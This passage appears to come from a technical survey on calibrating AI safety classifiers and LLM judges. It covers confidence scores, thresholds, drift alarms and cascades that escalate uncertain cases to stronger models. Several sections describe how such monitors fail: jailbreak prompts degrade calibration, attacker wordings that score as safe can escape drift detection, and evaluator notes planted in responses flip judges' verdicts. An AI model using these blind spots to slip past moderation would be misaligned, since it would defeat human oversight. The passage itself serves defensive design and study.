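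Many of the verdicts in the peak near 100% were wrong. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks, from 4.4% to 33.8% for WildGuard and from 9.0% to 68.1% for Llama Guard.

Some of this variation comes from the mix of labels. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, so a model that labeled everything unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them. Llama Guard's 68.1% comes from one of these sets, so it labeled many harmful prompts safe with high confidence.

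Calibration was worse on prompts that contained jailbreak attacks. The six models that can classify prompts had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3% on these prompts, and between 12.1% and 30.8% on the responses to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack changes the wording of the prompt more than the wording of the response.

This is a reason to score responses as well as prompts, but a response score can partly measure the prompt. When the researchers replaced every response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones, although the blank response was equally safe in both cases.

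### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Liu and colleagues tried to repair the scores without retraining the models. Their first method was temperature scaling, in which a temperature of T changes the score to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s)/T))

With T = 2, a difference of 4 gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Engineers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled data. The NLL is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it penalises confident errors heavily. Most of the benchmarks had no separate data for fitting, so the researchers fitted T on the 450 prompts of XSTest and used that value for all the benchmarks.

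Contextual calibration needs no labels. The engineer asks the guard model to classify an input without content, in this case a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. If the model gives the space a probability u₀ of being unsafe and s₀ of being safe, the corrected odds for any other input are

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [s₀ / u₀]

The table gives the average ECE in percent before and after each repair.

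| Guard model | Prompts: before | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: before | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
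| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but never by more than 3.3 points. It made MD-Judge's calibration worse, probably because MD-Judge wasn't overconfident to begin with. The weak result is partly due to using a temperature fitted on other data, since one fitted on 100 items from WildGuardMix worked better on that benchmark.

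Contextual calibration improved the calibration of five of the six models on prompts but badly hurt WildGuard's. WildGuard assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. A prompt that scored 0.01 now scores 0.67. On the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less. On OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The correction keeps prompts in the same order, but an operator who left the threshold at 0.5 would start blocking a lot of harmless traffic.

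More recent classifiers have smaller calibration errors, with an ECE below 5% for both Na's small guard model and Jev. The test sets differ, so these figures don't prove that guard models have improved. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu made a fairer comparison by running four guard models on the same items, half of them harmful. Their ECEs were 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlaps with some of the benchmarks used.

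### How the wording of the question changes the score

A general-purpose model can also act as a safety classifier if the operator instructs it to begin its answer with a label. Small changes in the wording of those instructions have large effects. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that read both images and text. They told each model to answer "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, wording the same request in 15 ways.

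An item's score varied across the 15 wordings, with an average standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.30 depending on the model and the benchmark. An item could therefore score 0.3 with one wording and 0.7 with another. The models were most often wrong on the items whose scores varied most.

Scores from single wordings were badly overconfident. For each combination of model and benchmark, the wording with the median negative log-likelihood (NLL) had a mean confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above its accuracy. In all 14 combinations, this wording had a worse NLL than a classifier that gives every item a score of 0.5.

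Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings gave a lower NLL than the best single wording in 13 of the 14 combinations. This takes 15 queries per item, but averaging three wordings gave about 60% of the improvement. An operator with labelled data can instead choose one wording and calibrate its scores. The single calibrated wording did better than the calibrated average on new images from the benchmark that supplied the labels (an NLL of 0.546 against 0.566), but the calibrated average did better on a different benchmark (0.651 against 0.680).

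Choosing a wording by NLL alone can select one that performs worse than guessing. This happened with two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, where the selected wording had an AUROC below 0.5. The models made more errors with that wording than with the others, but they made them with less confidence, which lowered the NLL.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether thresholds transfer. They set each model's threshold on UnsafeBench training images so that it flagged at most 1%, 5% or 10% of the safe ones, then applied the thresholds to new UnsafeBench images and to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with text queries. The table shows the results for the average of 15 wordings.

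| Target false positive rate | UnsafeBench: actual rate | UnsafeBench: recall | HoliSafe-Bench: actual rate | HoliSafe-Bench: range across models | HoliSafe-Bench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% to 14.2% | 17.3% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 2.6% to 27.0% | 40.7% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 44.3% | 26.7% | 11.9% to 34.2% | 53.5% |

The thresholds worked fairly well on new images from the same source. On the other benchmark, the false positive rate was about five times the 1% target and more than three times the 5% target. Calibration didn't help, since at the 5% target the calibrated average flagged 17.4% of safe items and the calibrated single wording flagged 19.5%. The harmless items came from a different source, so the guarantee for thresholds set on harmless data no longer applied. A standard safety margin would also be hard to apply, because in the table's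 ranges some models stayed well under their limit while others exceeded it many times over.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Hu compared two ways of getting a confidence score from the same verdict. Six general-purpose models judged about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, from seven benchmarks. Each model chose whether to flag each item, then stated its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability the model gave to the token for its choice.

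Calibration and ranking had different top performers. The table reports ranking as the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among the verdicts an operator keeps, starting with only the most confident and gradually adding the rest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | ECE: token | ECE: token, after temperature scaling | ECE: stated | AURC: token | AURC: stated |
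|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 3.5 | 16.6 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 32.9 |

For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated, but token probabilities ranked errors better. An operator with labelled data should prefer token probabilities, because calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Stated confidence is still useful when a vendor doesn't reveal token probabilities. The models were fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, and larger current models may state their confidence more accurately.

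Temperature scaling worked much better for Hu than for Liu and colleagues, reducing the ECE by a factor of about 3 to 6. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same benchmarks. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, whereas Liu and colleagues considered only values up to 5.

A classifier can have a low overall ECE and still fail on one kind of item. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs in the table but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. Its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items. In a service where harm is rare, the overall ECE would mostly reflect calibration on harmless items, so OLMo would appear very well calibrated.

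### When scores take only a few values

Two 2026 studies outside the field of safety show how the shape of a distribution can limit what a threshold does. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, almost all about short passages of text. The model answered 81% correctly. The researchers then compared methods for deciding which answers to accept without human review.

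The model gave only 8 distinct confidence values across all 10,705 answers when it wrote its confidence with the answer, and only 13 when it judged the answer in a separate call. The table compares these two methods with three that give continuous scores: an activation probe, the average token probability of the answer, and Laya, a decision-only judge with open weights. The last column gives the share of answers an operator could accept if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct.

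| Method | Distinct values | ECE | Resolution | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Continuous | 22% | 0.064 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | Continuous | 11% | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Laya | Continuous | 7% | 0.029 | 0.2% |
| Separate judging call | 13 | 7% | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 8 | 7% | 0.012 | 0.0% |

The methods with the lowest ECE were the least useful. Resolution explains why. It measures how far the accuracy in each bin lies from the overall accuracy:

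resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − acc)²

If 81% of answers are right, a method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.81 has an ECE of zero and a resolution of zero. The two prompted methods came close to this because most of their scores were near the overall accuracy. The probe's scores were too low on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset, cut the probe's ECE from 22% to 0.6% without changing how it ranked the answers.

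In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), three small models graded 2,100 samples of students' mathematical reasoning and gave confidence scores from 0 to 100. A larger model from the same company regraded the cases with confidence below a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100, although it was wrong in 10.5% of cases.

No threshold brought the Gemini pair within the study's target, which was agreement with human graders at most 0.02 below that of the large model alone, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The best threshold escalated 13% of the cases and reached 0.783, compared with 0.740 for the small model and 0.810 for the large one. Burleigh calls the confidence distribution near-degenerate, but using it to escalate cases still closed more than half of the gap between the two models. No threshold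 closed the rest at a reasonable cost.

Scores with the same number of distinct values can differ in usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 values, as many as the judging call that Alves and Vermeersch found nearly useless. Yet its pair came within 0.017 of the large model while escalating only 7% of cases, because Haiku's errors were concentrated at the lower values.

### Four shapes and what they permit

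When a histogram has two separate peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, the threshold is easy to choose because moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 changes few decisions. A review band between the peaks takes little reviewer time because it holds few items. The operator also has little room to trade false alarms for misses. Gemma 3 12B produced this kind of distribution in the experiments by Weng and colleagues. With 14 of the 15 wordings, its mean confidence on the UnsafeBench training images was between 97% and 99%, but it was wrong on 27% to 37% of them. At least 87% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9, so a review band that ended there would have missed them.

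In live traffic, where harm is rare, the scores usually form a single peak near 0. A histogram of confidence can look the same for this shape as for one with peaks near both 0 and 1, so it is better to plot p, the predicted probability of harm. With a single peak, most of the thresholds an operator might choose lie inside the peak, where a tiny change can move thousands of exchanges across the threshold. Logits help because they separate items whose scores all round to 0.00, but they can't show whether the peak contains harmful exchanges.

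When many scores fall between the extremes, the operator can choose almost any escalation rate. The scores may be spread out because the classifier separates many degrees of risk, or because they are noisy. Laya's scores covered a continuous range and were well calibrated, but almost none of its high scores were reliable enough for a 95% target. An engineer can also spread the scores out by dividing the logits by a temperature. Dividing by 9, the best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B, lowers a confidence of 0.998 to 0.66 without changing any verdict.

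When the scores cluster at a few values, a threshold can only separate one cluster from the next, so changing which items are flagged means moving a whole cluster at once. Reviewing a random sample from a cluster keeps a review team within its budget but doesn't find the items most likely to be wrong.

None of these shapes shows how accurate a classifier is, because a histogram of confidence scores looks the same whether the verdicts are right or wrong. Four of the wordings tested with Gemma 3 had the same mean confidence of 98.3%, but their error rates were 27.9%, 28.0%, 32.0% and 37.1%.

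The shape of the distribution is informative only if the score is perfectly calibrated. The accuracy in each bin then equals the mean confidence there, so the resolution equals the variance of the confidence scores, and a wider spread means better separation of right and wrong verdicts. But the operator needs labels to check whether the score is calibrated, and needs new ones when the traffic changes.

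### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled scores

Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy without new labels. The simplest uses the mean confidence as the estimate. On Hu's benchmarks, that would have given an average of 94% for the six general-purpose models, whose actual accuracy was 74%.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for this kind of overconfidence. The operator uses a labelled data set to find the confidence t at which the share of items above t equals the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, t is the value that 90% of items exceed. For new, unlabelled traffic, the share of items above the same t estimates the classifier's accuracy. The method assumes that any new errors will have low confidence. It also needs scores with enough distinct values, because if they cluster at only three values, there may be no t that matches the accuracy.

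The share of answers scoring above a threshold can reveal a drop in accuracy when the score tracks correctness well. Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six data sets it had not been trained on, where the accuracy of the answers fell from 81% to 65%. Their precision and recall figures imply that the share of answers scoring above 0.5 fell by 18 points, from about 65% to 47%, close to the 16-point drop in accuracy. They didn't use average thresholded confidence, which would have set a different threshold, but an operator watching this share would have had a reasonably accurate warning of the drop.

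The same reasoning fails badly on the safety scores from Weng and colleagues. At the 5% target, the average of 15 wordings flagged about 15% of the UnsafeBench test images and 27% of the HoliSafe-Bench items. An operator could try to estimate the share of harmful items from these figures by assuming that recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

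For HoliSafe-Bench this gives (0.274 − 0.060) / (0.297 − 0.060), or about 90%, but the true figure was 43%. Much of the increase in flags came from safe items, and this was not visible in the unlabelled scores.

Attacks are an even harder case. In the example service with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is wrong about 9,180 of the 1,000,000 exchanges, so its accuracy is 99.08%. Average thresholded confidence would set t so that 9,180 exchanges have confidence below it. Suppose attackers then discover a wording that always scores 0.02, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and use it to send 10,000 harmful requests. If 0.98 is above t, the method counts all of these requests as correctly classified. The estimated accuracy rises slightly to 99.09%, while the true accuracy falls to 98.1% and recall drops from 70.5% to 12%.

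No other formula based on the scores alone could avoid this in general, because 10,000 harmless requests that each scored 0.02 would produce the same data.

### Changes in the histogram as a drift alarm

A more modest use of unlabelled scores is to compare each day's histogram with an earlier one and investigate large differences. One common measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in each bin's share of the scores. It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap.

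This measure barely responds to changes in rare harm. In the earlier example, attackers rephrased 450 requests so that they moved from the top bin to the bottom one. That changes the measure by only 0.00045, and it wouldn't change a histogram of confidence at all if the histogram's top bin started at 0.9. Watching the top bin by itself works much better. Random variation in a bin of 1,500 exchanges has a standard deviation of about 39, so a fall to 1,050 would stand out, though real traffic varies more than that from day to day. The 10,000 new requests at 0.02 would be harder to spot, because they would add only about 1% to the lowest bin and leave the others unchanged.

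The alarm can also go off when the traffic hasn't changed, because a vendor's update or a small edit to the instructions could shift the histogram. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions, OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate on a set of everyday moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. To tell whether the classifier or the traffic has changed, the operator can regularly rescore a fixed set of old exchanges. Those scores change only when the classifier or its instructions do, so if they are the same as before when the alarm goes off, the traffic must have changed.

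A stable histogram is weak evidence that the classifier still works, and a second classifier's histogram helps little with blind spots that both share. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people regularly review a sample of the high-confidence answers to detect drift and collect data for retraining. For a safety classifier, that sample has to include exchanges from the lowest bin, because requests from a successful attack would be scored there.

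## Experiments that escalate the cases a judge is unsure about

Sending the least confident verdicts to a stronger judge only helps if the first stage makes most of its mistakes at low confidence and the stronger judge gets those cases right. Checking either condition requires labels, so researchers run cascades on labelled items and count the errors that remain. Li and colleagues did this in detail with Jev as the first stage and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as the stronger judge.

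Only 381 of the experiment's 5,172 judgments, about 7%, concern safety, and these are all pairs of responses from RewardBench. The full set includes 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences between answers, and 350 from JudgeBench, in which one answer to a difficult question is correct and the other is wrong. Another 3,000 judgments are of answers from HaluEval, which the judge checks against a supplied passage. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how escalation by confidence works than of how many errors a safety cascade would make.

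### The design

Jev compares each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because judges sometimes favour a response for its position. Let p₁(x, y) be the probability Jev gives to the first response when it sees x and then y. The average probability that response A is better is

p̄(A) = ½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

The confidence is the larger of p̄(A) and 1 − p̄(A). Suppose Jev gives A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first, and gives B a probability of 0.15 when B comes first, which leaves 0.85 for A. The average, p̄(A), is (0.97 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.91, so a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 accepts A. If Jev had given B a probability of 0.40 when B came first, the average would be 0.785 and the pair would go to GPT-6.

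GPT-6 judges each escalated pair without seeing Jev's output, and its verdict is final. In a timing test on 120 judgments, GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and Jev cost $0.044, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many pairs it escalates.

### A threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 from a grid of candidates, using 96 labelled pairs (64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench). They then applied it to 1,610 pairs they had not used to choose it.

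| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Jev's errors among the escalated pairs | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 82% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 90% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 85% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the fee, but the results differed between the two benchmarks. On RewardBench, Jev alone matched GPT-6, so an operator could get GPT-6's accuracy without escalating anything. On JudgeBench, Jev was almost 12 points behind. The cascade closed nearly all of that gap, but it escalated about two thirds of the pairs and saved only a third of the fee.

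The pooled row mostly reflects RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs. An earlier version of the study used 510 of these pairs, slightly more than half of them from JudgeBench. With the same threshold, the cascade escalated 46% of those pairs, cost 57% as much as GPT-6 and was 0.6 points less accurate.

A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger judge when the two judges make different mistakes. Of the 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 got wrong, and wrong on 54 that GPT-6 got right. Jev made most of its mistakes at low confidence, so the cascade kept many of Jev's correct verdicts and replaced many of its wrong ones. Some of this advantage may come from errors in the benchmark's labels. A researcher re-judged 400 of the pairs without seeing the labels or the verdicts. The two judges had disagreed on 29 of these, and the final human decisions favoured GPT-6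 on 17 and Jev on 5. The results are better evidence that the cascade can match GPT-6 than that it can beat it.

Li and colleagues also checked how much the confidence score contributes, using all 4,850 public items. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. Escalating items at random for the same total fee gave 89.0%. On the 3,744 items that Jev judged with a confidence of at least 0.9, Jev and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%). On the other 1,106, GPT-6 was more accurate (75.0%, compared with 67.7% for Jev).

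HaluEval is the closest of the three benchmarks to moderation in format, because the judge gives a yes/no verdict on a single text. A confidence threshold of 0.9 escalated 17% of the answers and kept accuracy within 0.2 points of GPT-6's, at 20% of its fee. But many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Both judges disagreed with the labels on 26 items in a 240-answer subset, and human reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. Wrong labels can make a threshold look better or worse than it is, and they tend to occur where confidence is low.

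### Two rules for choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the operator runs both judges on a small set of labelled items from the intended traffic and simulates the cascade at each candidate threshold. Each item gets a value d, which is −1 if the cascade is wrong and GPT-6 alone is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The mean, d̄, is the cascade's gain or loss in accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone.

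Li and colleagues compared two rules. The point rule accepts a threshold if the measured loss is at most two percentage points:

d̄ ≥ −0.02

The lower-bound rule also allows for sampling error:

d̄ − 1.645 s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here, s is the standard deviation of the d values, n is the number of labelled items, and the factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Under both rules, the operator uses the lowest threshold that passes, because that threshold escalates the fewest items. If none passes, the operator sends every item to the stronger judge.

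The rules gave different results on a set of 100 labelled pairs from PPE, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers. A threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which satisfies the point rule. If the cascade lost two pairs and gained none, s is 0.14 and the margin is 2.3 points, so the lower bound is −4.3 points. Under the lower-bound rule, 0.9 failed and the threshold rose to 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing. With 100 labels, even one loss with no gains would fail this rule, because the lower bound would be −2.6 points.

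Li and colleagues tested both rules 2,000 times. Each time, they drew a small labelled set from their 1,850 preference pairs, chose a threshold on that set and scored it on the remaining pairs. The point rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of the draws, and more labels didn't help. The rule selects the cheapest threshold within the tolerance, so the true loss tends to be close to two points and is often higher. Tong and colleagues found the same problem when they set thresholds on harmless items. The lower-bound rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5% with 96 labels. When each benchmark had its own threshold, the risk fell to 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192.

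These simulations drew the labelled items and the test items from the same pool, so they don't account for the risk that traffic will change. The point rule also chose the successful threshold of 0.9 described above, and it did worse with a different stronger judge.

### A threshold that failed to transfer

When GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was the stronger judge, the point rule gave a threshold of 0.7 on the same 96 pairs. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 on the held-out RewardBench pairs. On JudgeBench, it escalated only 28.5% of the pairs and scored 4.8 points lower.

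The labelled set was too small to reveal this. Only 32 of its 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, so a 4.8-point loss there is one or two mistakes. Over all 96 pairs, that is a loss of 1.6 points, which is within the tolerance. Cascades that began with GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3 Flash also met the tolerance on the labelled pairs, then lost 7.4 and 4.4 points on JudgeBench. In moderation, a labelled set made up mostly of easy requests could hide a similar loss on a less common type of harm.

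A small labelled set can also lead an operator to escalate nothing. Five of the candidates for the stronger judge were no more accurate than Jev on the 96 pairs, so the point rule set a threshold of 0.5 for each. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so the cascade never used the stronger judge.

A threshold applies only to the form of question it was chosen for. When Jev had to pick the best of four responses, a threshold of 0.5 escalated 20% of the prompts and matched GPT-6, while 0.9 escalated 71%. Confidence is lower when four labels share the probability. Jev's probabilities also differed by an average of 0.055 when Li and colleagues asked a two-way question as a yes/no statement instead of a choice between labels. With a threshold of 0.9, a difference of that size could change whether many items go to the stronger judge.

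### A live test on harder material

For their final test, Li and colleagues wrote down the whole procedure before calling any model. They took 500 PPE pairs and 270 JudgeBench pairs with responses from a different model. In each set, they used 100 pairs to choose a threshold with the lower-bound rule and ran the cascade live on the rest.

| Workload | Threshold | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
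|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both (570) | As above | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 exactly on both sets. The match is less impressive on JudgeBench, where the cascade accepted only 18 of Jev's 170 verdicts. On PPE it accepted 129, and the 95% interval for the difference from GPT-6 runs from −1 to +1 points. More usefully, the rule escalated more pairs when the first stage was weak. The general threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 60% of the pairs and lost 0.5 points overall, and a threshold of 0.8 would have lost 3.0 points.

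The live cascade hardly saved any time. Its median response took 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone, because most pairs waited for both judges. In an earlier live run on easier material, where the cascade escalated 46.5% of the pairs, the median was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10. The slowest responses improved much less, which matters to an operator who holds each message until the check finishes.

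### Where low confidence is a poor guide

Jev's confidence was less useful when the worse response was the more elaborate one. RM-Bench, a set of response pairs on chat, code, mathematics and safety, varies how elaborately each response is written and is designed to keep its content the same. Among the cases Jev judged with a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong in 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse one was. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.76. On the pairs where the worse response was more elaborate, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored 1.0 point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have closed this gap but escalated 76% of the pairs.

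In the RM-Bench safety pairs where the worse response was the more elaborate one, Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 on harmful requests, which should be refused (96.9% against 97.2%). It was less accurate on requests that should be answered (80.4% against 90.0%). A cascade that used Jev to detect unnecessary refusals would therefore need a separate threshold for that task.

Judges were highly confident but barely better than chance when they had to find false claims in general prose without a reference text. On 200 responses, Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%, but their average confidence was 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so a threshold would have picked out its errors no better than chance. Even with a perfect signal, escalating to GPT-5.4 would have gained little, because it was nearly as inaccurate.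 People or models with access to sources would have to check such claims.

A milder failure occurred on PPE pairs that test explicit formatting instructions, where Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the other PPE sources. Low confidence is a good basis for escalation when the first judge is usually right and its mistakes are mostly close calls that the stronger judge can settle. An operator can check this by measuring both judges' accuracy on labelled items below the threshold and a sample of those above it, separately for each kind of case.

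OpenAI's content filter rejected three of GPT-6's 9,000 RM-Bench requests under its biology policy, and Li and colleagues counted these as errors. Rejections could be more common in a safety cascade, which deliberately sends suspicious material to its stronger judge. The operator needs to decide in advance whether to block rejected requests, pass them or send them to a person.

### Other judges

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) also escalated uncertain cases, from a decision-only judge (Jev or pplx-decider) to a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Subramanian set the thresholds on a separate development set. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that a response followed the instructions, the cascade reached 90.7% accuracy when it escalated 10% of the items. At 17% it reached 91.7%, the same as Opus alone. On JudgeBench it reached 91.5% with 41% escalated and 92.3%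 with 60%, while Opus alone reached 94.4%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern, in which a cascade matches the stronger judge with few escalations on one benchmark but needs far more on another.

First-stage judges differed in how well their confidence detected their own errors. Jev and pplx-decider had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90, while Kev-4B, a much smaller judge, had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81. Li and colleagues found that judges also differed in their confidence in verdicts that changed when the order of two responses was reversed. Of the 95 verdicts that Jev changed, 92 had a confidence below 0.9, so a cascade with that threshold would have escalated them. For the generative models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, more than half of the changed verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9.

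Published rankings may not help an operator choose a judge. Subramanian found that a public leaderboard of decision-only judges predicted their accuracy with a correlation of 0.96 across 12 models. Li and colleagues used an edition of the same leaderboard and found a rank correlation of only 0.12 across 17 open models. The two studies used different models and benchmarks. Both correlations concern accuracy, but a cascade also depends on how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

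Judges differ even more in how well they resist manipulation. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong response of each pair. This reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts, 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, and none of DReX-Max's. Users of a chat assistant can put such notes in their messages, and escalation catches the resulting errors only if the note also lowers the judge's confidence.

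Subramanian also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6, write one short reference answer for each prompt, and the decision-only judge checked whether a response agreed with it. This raised Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench from 82.3% to 91.4%, about what the cascade achieved by escalating 41% of the items. With 16 responses to each prompt, the method cost $0.0051 per prompt, compared with $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 judged every response with reasoning. It works for questions with a definite answer, but many moderation decisions don't have one.

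### A cascade for video safety

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade that assigns a video to one of six harmful categories or labels it safe. The first stage is an activation probe on a small model that processes images and text. If the probe's highest category probability is at least 0.9, the system accepts the probe's label. Otherwise, a second model writes captions for the frames, and the first model reasons about the video using those captions and the probe's scores.

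The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 644 labelled videos, most of them harmful. At 0.5, the probe kept 96.9% of the videos and was right on 85.7% of those. At 0.9, it kept 67.4% and was right on 94.9%. These figures imply that the probe was right on only about 65% of the videos with confidence between 0.5 and 0.9, so its confidence was a useful guide to its errors.

They then tested the system on 535 AI-generated videos. The table gives the share of videos in each category that received the correct label.

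| Category | Probe alone | Reasoning on every video | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Abuse | 52.2% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Violence | 64.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Misinformation | 52.0% | 77.8% | 76.4% |
| Illegal activities | 73.1% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Extremism | 88.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Safe | 87.6% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| Average of categories | 73.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Seconds per video | 0.04 | 5.02 | 1.76 |

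The cascade matched the average accuracy of full reasoning in about a third of the time. Most of the gain over the probe came from the misinformation and abuse categories. But escalation also raised the false positive rate from 12.4% to 20.5%, because the reasoning stage labelled some safe videos as harmful after the probe had labelled them correctly. The average gives each category equal weight, so it understates the effect of these false positives on a platform where nearly all videos are safe. The probe alone would make fewer errors in total on such a platform.

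The second stage also depends heavily on the first. Without the captions and the probe's scores, its average accuracy fell to 69.7%, below that of the probe alone, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had been trained to use both. With the scores but no captions, it reached 75.4%. In one example, the model changed its verdict from safe to misinformation after it received the probe's scores, which favoured misinformation by 0.641 to 0.358. A second judge that receives the first judge's scores has more information, but it is more likely to repeat the first judge's mistakes than one that works independently, as GPT-6 did in Li and colleagues' study.

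With seven labels, the confidence threshold can also escalate a video just because the probe splits its probability between harmful categories. If the probe gives violence 0.50, extremism 0.45 and safe 0.05, its confidence is only 0.50, even though it puts the probability that the video is harmful at 0.95. An operator who only wants to decide whether to block the video should add up the probabilities of the harmful categories and apply the threshold to the total.

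### How many labels a threshold needs

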